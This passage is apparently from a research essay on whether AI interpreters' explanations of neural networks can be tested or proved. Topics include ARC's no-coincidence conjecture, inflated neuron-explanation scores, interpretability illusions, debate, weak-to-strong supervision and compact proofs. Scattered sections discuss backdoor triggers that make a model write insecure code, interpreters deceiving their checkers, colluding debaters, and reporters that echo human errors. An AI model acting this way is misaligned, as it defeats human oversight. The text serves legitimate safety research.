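Katz and colleagues' own experiments support this reply. They tested 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons, from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each neuron can be on or off, so a naive method might have had to consider 2³⁰⁰ cases, but their program could ignore most of the neurons most of the time. It proved, for example, that a network would always advise that the way was clear when the other aircraft was far enough away. The program also checked whether small changes to one input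 could alter the advice, which took from a second to about four hours in the published results. Checking this for all inputs at once succeeded only on small networks. Qwen3-32B has more than 5,000 times as many MLP neurons as each collision-avoidance network has in total.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have structure that makes their circuits easier to find, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Existing methods often disagree with each other or find circuits that don't behave like the full network. This evidence isn't very strong, because these methods might be missing structure that a better method would use.

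### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC has tried to state precisely what it would mean for such structure to exist. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* applies this to circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. Each circuit turns 3n bits into 3n bits and is reversible, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

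Suppose n is 10. About a million inputs end in ten zeros. If their outputs were random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of also ending in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 that do. The chance of getting none is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits still produce none for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

The conjecture is that there is always a reason, and that an efficient program can check it. The program receives a circuit and a proposed explanation of reasonable length. It must accept some explanation for every circuit with the property, and no explanation for 99% of random circuits. It may wrongly accept explanations for some of the remaining 1%. Without this allowance, every circuit that never does a particular thing would have a short proof of that fact. This would prove that NP equals coNP, a famous open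 problem, and most experts consider that equality unlikely.

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) take a step towards a version of the conjecture for neural networks. They show that wide, deep networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs for different inputs if the average output of the activation function is zero. Some common activation functions meet this condition, but ordinary ReLU does not. Such networks could replace the random circuits in the conjecture, with the coincidence being that no input in a given set makes all the outputs negative. They argue that if the conjecture is true, it would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, and that if it is false, incomprehensible circuits may be common and people should expect to find them in AI models.

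Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture, which ARC formulated in 2023. ARC suspects that even if the conjecture is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by pure chance. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, given one further assumption, a slightly weaker version implies much stronger ones. ARC's research programme partly depends on the conjecture, but ARC had not worked on it directly "for a while" before posting it on the Alignment Forum.

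Even a proof that good explanations of neural networks exist wouldn't provide a way to find them. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director considers it very likely that they exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is tractable. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. People also might not understand the explanations. ARC's *Competing with sampling* allows for explanations as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, because an algorithm would read them. If no other kind exists, an AI could have a large advantage over people.

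So far, ARC's methods work mainly on networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to estimate a network's average output from its weights without running it. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was sometimes as accurate as running the network on random inputs, with less than a hundredth of the computation. It could also sometimes estimate, to within 30%, the probability of events about 100 times rarer than sampling could measure with similar computation. An estimate like that for a trained model could reveal a risk of dangerous behaviour that no test had triggered. But training creates patterns that the method doesn't track, and ARC says it doesn't yet fully understand how to find and use them in even one non-trivial example.

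### What a superhuman interpreter could still do

If the usual assumptions hold, no interpreter can efficiently determine, for every network, whether it ever does a particular thing, or find the smallest circuit behind a behaviour. An interpreter that has only the finished weights also can't reliably find what a skilled adversary has hidden with cryptography. These limits apply to human researchers too, so they don't show that a superhuman AI's lead over people would be small.

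The theorems don't prevent an AI from describing every neuron, tracing how a model reaches a particular answer, or finding a trigger and demonstrating it. An AI could also estimate how often a model misbehaves, or prove something about one particular network, such as a minimum level of accuracy. It could answer most questions correctly if allowed to leave the hardest ones unanswered.

Finding a model's aim may be possible too, if the networks that training produces are easier to interpret than the worst case. But the interpreter can't guarantee for every network that no input will make the model act against that aim. It might correctly find that a model is trying to write secure code, yet be unable to rule out that a particular date in the input would make it write insecure code.

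## Testing an explanation against the network

Even if an interpreter can't prove that its explanation holds for every input, others can test it. A useful explanation implies something about what the network will do, and anyone with the weights can run the network and check. The tester doesn't have to trust the interpreter or know how it reached its conclusion, so the same tests work on explanations from a person, GPT-4 or a superhuman AI.

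| Test | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a unit's activations on new inputs | Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow, if the inputs include cases that expose the error | Whether the network uses the unit |
| Predict what happens when someone ablates or changes a part | Parts that carry information the network never uses | Parts whose loss other parts make up for, and changes that work by a route the network doesn't normally use |
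| Replace a part with its description and see whether the network still works | Omissions that matter on ordinary inputs | Omissions that matter only on rare inputs |
| Recover an answer that the tester already knows | Methods that give plausible but wrong answers | Failures on networks unlike the test ones, and answers that the interpreter remembered or guessed |

### High scores for poor descriptions

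GPT-4 wrote descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and the best ones scored at least 0.8 out of 1. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues retested 300 of these high-scoring descriptions, picked at random from about 1,700 by their count. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. If the neuron didn't fire on a phrase, the researchers counted a false positive. They also searched a large collection of text for passages that did make the neuron fire, and counted any that didn't fit the description as false negatives.

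On average, neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that matched their descriptions, and only 50% of the passages that made neurons fire matched the descriptions. The F1 score, which combines the two figures, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

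Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. This low threshold could account for many of the false negatives, because descriptions written from a neuron's strongest activations may not cover its weak ones. It can't account for the false positives, because a higher threshold would only have produced more of them.

The original score missed these errors because it used only ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but this affects the score only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance is about 0.5%.

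Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had the effects that their descriptions implied. If some neurons represent the year in "The year after 2023 is", then replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer "2001". The researchers tried such swaps on tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of verbs and naming capitals. On most of the tasks, neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words changed it much more often, so there were groups of neurons that affected the answer, but the descriptions didn't identify them. The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

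### How the scoring went wrong

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, traced the gap between the two sets of scores to the choice of passages. They ran two checks on 18 scoring methods, starting each time with the best description of a unit. One check removed half of the inputs the description covered, and the other added an equal number of wrong ones. A sound score should fall in both cases. Only five methods passed, including F1 and ordinary correlation. Correlation passed when the inputs were a random sample, but when half of them were the inputs that activated the unit most strongly, as in the original GPT-4 scores, adding wrong inputs lowered it for only about 60% of units.

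Most of the failures came from rare concepts. If a concept appears in one input out of 1,000, a description that covers twice as many inputs as it should is still 99.9% accurate. This problem particularly affects sparse autoencoder features, because most of them are active on very little text.

Tests that generate text from a description have the opposite bias. He and colleagues used one to reject the label "third-person singular verbs" for a feature, because text written from the label didn't activate it. Their trained interpreter found that the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. But if the feature had also responded to something else, the test couldn't have revealed it, because the generated text covers only what the description mentions.

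A feature can have a reasonable description and still fail to activate on much of the text it should respond to. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4.1-mini passages that activated a feature, without any description, and had it write ten similar ones. Among 1,347 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.9, 82 activated on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. People who compared the passages without knowing their source rated 79% of those that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from ones that did, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it. A feature that seems to stand for harmful requests could therefore fail to activate on many of them, and someone using it as an alarm would not learn this from its description score.

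### Whether the network uses what it represents

A description can predict activations well and still reveal nothing the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). In many settings, descriptions of the resulting features scored about as well as those for the trained models. The scores were near chance only when they replaced the representation of each word with fresh noise every time it appeared.

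These descriptions may have been accurate, because features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular words, and a network can keep words apart without any training. In trained models, features in later layers were less tied to particular words. The trained and random models were also easier to tell apart when they were small. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely scoring a random network for comparison, which takes few resources and requires no judgement about what a good explanation looks like.

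To find out whether a network uses a feature, someone has to change it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) argues that researchers should do this before they report either a sparse autoencoder feature or a sentence from a natural language autoencoder, whose translations often contain false statements. The edit itself needs care. Running the model on an autoencoder's edited reconstruction also deletes whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, and the output may change for that reason alone. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give a version that avoids this:

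h′ = h + D(z′ − z).

Here h is the original activation, z lists how active each feature is, z′ is the edited list, and D contains the features' directions. The edit changes h only through the difference between the two lists, so the part of h that the autoencoder missed stays in place. According to the survey, a predicted change in behaviour is moderate evidence for a feature's role, and stronger evidence requires testing other pathways that could have produced the same result.

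Replacement is a more demanding test because the description has to perform the part's function in the network. One common score compares the damage from the replacement with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Suppose a model's prediction error is 2.7 normally, 2.8 with the replacement and 7.7 with zeros. The replacement then avoids 98% of the damage. However, zeroing a whole layer is so destructive that almost any replacement looks good by comparison. The replacement is also usually a list of numbers from an autoencoder, not a description in words, so a good score doesn't show that anyone could understand the replacement.

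### An agent that matched the experts

Explanations are easier to grade when the correct answer is known. For example, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons in the final layer of image classifiers, where each neuron stands for a category that the developers chose. Developers don't choose the roles of a language model's internal parts, so researchers often treat published human explanations as the correct answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* shows how this approach can go wrong.

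The agent in that study, Claude Opus 4.1, worked on six circuits that people had already explained, in models ranging from GPT-2 small to a 7-billion-parameter Llama. The circuits' tasks included completing acronyms, choosing a year later than a given one, and keeping track of which object is in which box. The agent received a list of each circuit's components, experimented on them one at a time and described each one's role, making about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar roles. GPT-5 matched each of the agent's descriptions to a published one.

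The agent's descriptions and groups agreed fairly well with the experts', but so did those from a single call to Claude that received a fixed set of results and couldn't run experiments. The agent had designed sensible tests of its hypotheses, but comparing final answers didn't measure that. The comparison was also lenient, because GPT-5 had only two to seven published descriptions to choose from for each circuit.

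Some of the published answers were doubtful. Researchers had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent didn't consistently find that pattern. In a check on 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent could therefore have scored lower for describing this head accurately.

Claude also had at least one of the answers in advance. Without running anything, it could list the attention heads, and their roles, in the circuit GPT-2 small uses to work out who receives something in a sentence. It never mentioned this prior knowledge during its investigation, and its descriptions mostly didn't use the published terms. It didn't recognise the paper on the box-tracking task, but it could still guess roughly the right algorithm from an example prompt.

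To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy barely fell until the scrambled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then dropped sharply, so it was using the evidence to some extent. With less scrambling, its accuracy could have come from memory or from patterns still visible in the data.

The study proposes a measure that needs no human answers. If two attention heads do the same job, putting one head's weights in place of the other's should hardly change the model's output. The researchers made these swaps for every pair of heads in a circuit, separately for the matrices that determine where a head attends and those that determine what it copies. The change in the output gave a distance between the heads. For each head, they then calculated

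s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance from the other heads in its group and b is its average distance from the heads in the nearest other group. The score is close to 1 if heads in the same group are interchangeable and heads in different groups are not.

Across five of the tasks, the experts' groups averaged between 0.02 and 0.21, the agent's between −0.13 and 0.07, and random groups between −0.28 and −0.18. By this measure, the agent did better than chance but usually worse than the experts, a less favorable result than in the comparison of descriptions. The measure scores only the grouping, so an agent that grouped the heads correctly but described them all wrongly would get full marks. Each score also relies on 40 prompts from a single task, and heads that are interchangeable in that task might do different things elsewhere.

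### A unit with three meanings

Researchers call an explanation that passes a reasonable test but is still wrong an interpretability illusion. In one kind, the explanation holds on one dataset and fails on another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran sentences from four datasets through BERT, a 2018 language model. Among questions from the website Quora, the ones that most activated unit 221 were about the meaning of songs by artists such as Johnny Cash. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences were about dated events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases.

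The researchers examined 25 units and found an average of 2.5 different patterns per unit. Random directions looked as meaningful as the units. They propose that each collection occupies its own region of BERT's representation space, and that sentences close together in a region tend to be alike. The most extreme sentences in any direction therefore share a theme, which depends on the collection.

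Unit 221 is one of the 768 numbers in BERT's final output, not an MLP neuron, so this case has little bearing on whether MLP neurons are readable, but more on how to test explanations. "Questions about the meaning of songs" would probably have passed a test on new sentences from Quora, because those sentences would have come from the same region. Testing on several datasets, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend, helps only if one of the datasets resembles the situation where the explanation will be used.

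### Interventions that take another route

An intervention can also have the expected effect through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and stops just before naming the person John is giving something to, GPT-2 small completes it with "Mary". Researchers had traced the circuit responsible and found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, nevertheless trained a direction in that MLP's activations to carry information about which name came first. When they copied the activation along this direction from a prompt with the names in the other order, the model's preference for the correct name fell by 46.7%. Copying all the MLP's activations instead raised the preference by 8%.

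A network with three hidden units shows how one direction can have a larger effect than the whole layer it belongs to. Given an input x, the units have activations x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The output is therefore always x, and it comes entirely from the third unit, because the first has no effect on the output and the second is always zero.

Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher copies activations from a run with the input 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The activations in the two runs differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of that difference along the direction is (2, 2, 0). The hidden units go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the edit turns part of the difference in the first unit into activation in the second unit, which is never active in a normal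 run. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the first two units normally carry the input to the output.

The GPT-2 direction seems to have worked similarly. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of it that the MLP's outgoing weights map to zero, its effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the third unit of the small network would fail the same check, even though it really does carry the input. Removing the part of its direction that has no effect through the output weights reduces the edited output from 5 to 1.8. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the edits changed the model's actual answer at most 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters when several components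 contribute to the same task. The objection about the third unit is a good reason not to rely on that check alone, but it doesn't explain why one direction in the MLP had a large effect when the whole MLP had none.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain how copying part of a state can have a larger effect than copying all of it. They prove that the effects of copying a state's perpendicular parts add up to approximately the effect of copying the whole state. On film reviews, one direction they trained in a small language model had three times the effect of the whole state. The rest of the state must therefore have had about minus two times the whole state's effect, pushing the output in the opposite direction. Training that rewards larger effects tends to select directions like this. When the researchers changed only the training goal, from a larger effect to matching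 the whole state's effect, most of the excess disappeared.

Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore recommend comparing any learned direction with the whole state. This comparison would reveal the problem in the GPT-2 case but not in the three-unit network, where copying the whole state also gives an output of 5. A more capable interpreter could also make this mistake. If it searches harder for a direction with a large effect, it may be more likely to find one that works through the wrong mechanism.

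### One case in 100,000

Suppose a model inserts a vulnerability into its code in one request out of 100,000, and an interpreter reports that the model always writes secure code. In a million requests, the report is wrong ten times, so it's 99.999% accurate. An explanation that correctly predicts 99% of ordinary cases can be wrong 10,000 times in a million, so it could miss all ten vulnerabilities.

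If the behaviour occurs with probability p, the chance that n random tests include it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 1/100,000, this gives:

| Random tests | Chance of meeting the behaviour at least once |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

A tester who runs 300,000 random requests without finding a vulnerability can be fairly confident that the model inserts one in fewer than one in 100,000 responses. But a model that answers ten million requests a day could still insert up to 100 vulnerabilities a day at that rate. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the tester recognises a vulnerability when one appears.

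Tests that change the network have the same weakness. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that researchers usually estimate the accuracy of interventions from randomly sampled inputs, because trying every input is impractical. Replacement scores are also averages over many inputs. If a replacement raised the prediction error by 10 on the one bad request in 100,000 and left it unchanged on the rest, the average error would rise by only 0.0001.

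Choosing the tests deliberately can be far more efficient. A tester who suspects that the date matters could try every year from 1900 to 2100 and would find a 2024 trigger within 201 runs. Goodfire's adversary similarly searches for the most damaging ablation instead of sampling ablations at random. But the tester has to suspect the right kind of trigger, and trying different years won't reveal one that depends on a customer's name.

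A better interpreter could help a lot here, because it might find the trigger in the weights or activations and propose a prompt that anyone could check by running the model.

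## Checking explanations that people cannot follow

An interpreter that finds a trigger can demonstrate it with a prompt, but no single prompt can confirm a report that no trigger exists. Prediction and ablation tests also help less when an explanation is a million steps long, depends on concepts people lack, or concerns situations nobody can stage, such as a model running a company.

An interpreter's report could be wrong by mistake, or because the interpreter is deliberately misleading the people checking it. People can't dismiss deliberate deception, because current models sometimes give false accounts of their own work. But training can also produce an interpreter that is unreliable without intending to deceive anyone.

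### What training on people's judgements rewards

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A network predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might tamper with the camera so it shows a diamond that is no longer there. To predict that video correctly, the network must represent the tampering somewhere. People would therefore like to train a "reporter" that reads the network's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

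They can train it only on questions they can answer themselves, and two very different reporters would do well on those. A "direct translator" finds the answer in the network's state and puts it into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with what a person would conclude from the video. Whenever people are right, both reporters give the same answer, so the training score can't distinguish them. When the video fools people into thinking the diamond is safe, the human simulator says that it is.

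The same thing could happen to an interpreter of neural networks. Suppose people ask it whether various models ever insert vulnerabilities into code, and reward it for agreeing with their conclusions. Every model in the table does insert them.

| Model | What people conclude | Truthful answer | Answer that matches people's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small enough to understand | It inserts them | Rewarded | Rewarded |
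| People misread it | It doesn't | Penalised | Rewarded |
| Too large to check | It doesn't seem to | Right, but never graded | Wrong, but never graded |

If people misread 50 models out of 1,000, an interpreter graded against their conclusions scores 95% if it is truthful and 100% if it predicts what they concluded. Christiano and colleagues point out that any human mistake in the training data favours the second kind, the human simulator, though they don't claim that training would always produce one. Truthful interpretation might be more natural to learn, because the network has already computed what is going on, but nobody can tell from the score which kind training has produced.

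Training gives natural language autoencoders less incentive to repeat what people believe, because it mainly rewards them for reconstructing activations. A false explanation can still be rewarded if it helps with reconstruction.

### Splitting an explanation into steps

One remedy is to split a long explanation into claims small enough for a person to check. Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can't understand, but he hopes that tools, perhaps AI tools, could break them into manageable chunks, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026).

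A long explanation needs very reliable steps. If each of 1,000 steps has a 99.9% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the whole explanation has only a 37% chance of being right. At 99.99% per step, the chance is 90%. But the errors won't be independent if the same person or AI checks every step. A checker who wrongly dismisses small weights as noise will repeat the mistake throughout, and the omissions may add up.

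*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) describes a related problem in a tiny transformer. The product of several matrices determines where the model attends, and this product is very close to a simple rank-one matrix. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately, each error was small. But without multiplying the matrices out, they couldn't rule out that the errors would reinforce each other, so the worst case they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

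Splitting an explanation into shorter steps also helps little when a step relies on a concept that people don't have, because they can't check that step however short it is.

### Debate between interpreters

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Suppose two interpreters disagree about the result of a million-step calculation inside a network. Each states the value it expects halfway through. If those values differ, the disagreement starts in the first half; otherwise it starts in the second. After 20 rounds of this, only one step is left, and a person can check it.

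This works because the dispute is about a calculation. However, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that an AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from facts it has learned and they haven't. Its example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. AlphaFold seems to solve a problem that is NP-hard in general, probably because it has learned something about the cases that occur in nature. An interpreter that had studied a million networks might likewise recognise the signs of a hidden aim from experience. An opponent could dispute the conclusion but would have no chain of steps to halve.

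*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to judge. Debate improved people's judgements, especially for those who had been less confident. When weaker language models were the judges, the effects ranged from significant improvements to declines in accuracy, and most settings showed no comparable gain.

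*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that a judge's performance rose with its general ability, while the debaters' performance stayed flat, so more persuasive debaters would not necessarily overwhelm a judge. According to the paper, debate could still fail if debaters cooperate instead of competing, or if some positions are easier to argue for whether or not they are true. In an audit, for example, only the side claiming that a model has a hidden trigger could prove its case with a single prompt.

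These debates weren't about the insides of networks, where judges would have less everyday knowledge to use. Debate also can't expose a mistake that both sides make. If neither interpreter has found the 2024 trigger, neither will mention it, and the judge will decide without knowing about it.

### Strong models with weak supervisors

People might not need to check everything correctly if a strong model can learn the intended behaviour from flawed feedback. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained strong models on the answers of weaker ones, and the strong models corrected some of the errors in those answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) discusses one possible reason. If the strong model already has a clear concept of the intended behaviour, adopting that behaviour may be a simpler way to fit the feedback than learning every error in it.

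This should work better for some errors than for others. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives which errors the strong model repeats. A model represents some patterns in its data much more strongly than others. Errors that line up with the strong patterns carry over to new cases, while the model can memorise the rest without much harm. Random slips by human checkers would mostly be harmless. A widespread misconception might carry over, because a model trained on human writing probably represents people's beliefs strongly. The model would then be more likely to learn the misconception, which is how a human simulator would arise.

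*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from theory that the main limits come from the weak supervisor and the training objective. It warns that a strong model trained for too long will overfit to weak supervision. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the strong model can outperform its weak supervisor by at least the amount by which the two disagree.

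A weak supervisor can also criticize part of an answer without judging the whole. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), comments from weak models improved stronger models' answers on tests of reasoning and alignment, but how reliably the comments helped depended heavily on their quality. Someone reviewing an explanation of a network could similarly ask why the interpreter had never tried dates, even if they couldn't follow the rest of it. But they couldn't raise that question if they had overlooked dates too.

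### Comparing independent interpreters

If three interpreters each misjudge 10% of models, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about the same model only 0.1% of the time. If they share all their errors, the figure is 10%, and their agreement adds no evidence beyond what one interpreter's judgment provides.

Language models seem to make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found this trend by measuring how often models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Harder questions explained little of it. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggested that changing the architecture might not be enough to make models' errors more diverse.

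Comparing different methods may be more useful than comparing similar models. Anthropic's researchers, for example, checked translated activations against a separate analysis of features, which is likely to go wrong in different ways. But both methods would miss a trigger that did not appear in the text they were run on.

Disagreement is informative too, but as with Goodfire's differing decompositions of one network, it doesn't always mean that somebody is wrong.

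### Why mathematicians can accept proofs they don't understand

In mathematics, people can accept a result even if an AI wrote the proof and no person could follow it. The AI writes the proof in a formal language, and a checking program tests whether each step obeys the rules of logic. A bad step fails the test whether the AI was careless or dishonest. People only have to trust the checking program and understand the statement that was proved.

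Interpreters usually lack both a checker and an exact statement to check. The claim that a network outputs the largest of four numbers is exact enough to prove, but the claim that a model is trying to write secure code is not, because there is no agreed formal definition of "trying" and no complete formal definition of "secure code".

For small networks with exactly defined tasks, researchers have turned explanations into proofs. A compact proof shows that a network is right on at least a certain share of all possible inputs, with less work than running the network on every input. The explanation supplies the shortcuts that reduce the work, and if it is wrong, the shortcuts fail and the proof guarantees a smaller share.

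### How far compact proofs have got

Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers, without MLPs, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network paid about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, then copied whatever it attended to. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. These are the average results for three of the 102 kinds of proof they tried:

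| What the proof relies on | Guaranteed accuracy | Calculations |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation; run every input | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| The network splits into three separate paths | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Larger numbers get more attention, and the network copies them | 70.2% | 2 million |

The middle proof needs about four million times less calculation than running every input. It checks only inputs with at most three different numbers, because a mathematical argument shows that a network that gets these right must also get the related ones right. The shortest proofs use more of the explanation but assume that everything it leaves out does the greatest possible harm, so the accuracy they guarantee is much lower than the networks' true accuracy.

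Even the guarantee of 95.3% leaves nearly 800,000 inputs on which the network might be wrong. That hardly matters for a network that compares numbers, but in another network, the inputs not covered by such a guarantee could easily include a hidden trigger.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to test rival explanations. They trained 100 small networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Other researchers had already published two different explanations of networks like these. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found structure that both had missed, and wrote a verifier that worked as follows:

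1. Read the explanation, which assigns each neuron a role.
2. Build an idealised network in which every neuron does exactly that.
3. Calculate by how much the idealised network prefers the right answer.
4. Calculate the most by which the real network could differ from it.
5. Count an input as proved if the difference is too small to change the answer.

The verifier can't guarantee more than the network's true accuracy, even if the explanation is wrong. An interpreter that assigned false roles would only get a weaker guarantee. Proof checkers are so useful in mathematics for the same reason.

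The proof guaranteed nearly 100% accuracy for about half the networks and nothing for the rest. It took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for running every input. When the researchers inspected the failures, they found that many of those networks didn't work in the way they had proposed, so the proof had exposed gaps in an explanation they believed. One of the older explanations gave no useful guarantee for any network.

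Intervention tests had revealed less. When Wu and colleagues repeated an earlier team's interventions on a network for which that team's explanation couldn't be true, they still got results in the same direction. But a failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, because the explanation may be correct but incomplete, or the mathematics may have been too conservative.

These proofs are hard to extend to large models, partly because people have had to design them by hand for each kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate the design with a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but represents many layers with one list of features. In tests on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the method gave meaningful guarantees for single MLP layers but not for the whole network.

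The trouble is again that worst-case errors accumulate. If e is the largest possible error after one layer, the bound after the next is

e′ = K × e + t,

where K is the most that the next layer can magnify a difference, and t is the new error the explanation introduces there. As a hypothetical example, take K = 2 and t = 0.01 in every layer. The bound is 0.15 after four layers, about 10 after ten, and about 2 × 10¹⁷ after 64, the number of layers in Qwen3-32B. The actual error might stay tiny throughout, but the proof couldn't show it.

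Part of the difficulty comes from several features affecting the same neuron at once. A training penalty on such interactions raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, while the crosscoder's reconstruction error rose by only 20%. That would make proofs easier, but still not easy enough for the full model.

Another approach is to prove a more limited claim. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verification software to find circuits in image models that provably agree with the full model over a continuous region of inputs. The guarantee covers every input in that region, including untested ones, but none outside it.

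Researchers can also give up certainty and use estimates, which, unlike proofs, can be wrong without warning. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of how errors typically behave. The Alignment Research Center takes a similar approach, estimating a network's average output from its weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) prove that for wide random networks of fixed depth, the advantage of estimating from weights over sampling can grow in proportion to the network's width.

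### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Where no proof is available, people might learn the concepts they lack. The best evidence comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program that had taught itself to play, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles.

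The researchers found each concept by comparing AlphaZero's activations along the line of play it preferred with those along lines it rejected. Each concept was a direction in the activations, with no name or description. They kept only concepts whose examples helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero improve, which eliminated 97.6% of them. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games didn't account for them better than human games did, leaving fewer than 2% of the original concepts.

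The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts, with four puzzles per concept. Next, they studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
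| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The advanced pawn left Black's king exposed, so in one continuation White could safely give up the queen. The grandmaster, who called the manoeuvre "clever", solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying the solutions and two of four afterwards.

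This is encouraging, but the sample is tiny and no comparison group studied other puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the practice may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. The scores may also understate what the players learned. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), notes that they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

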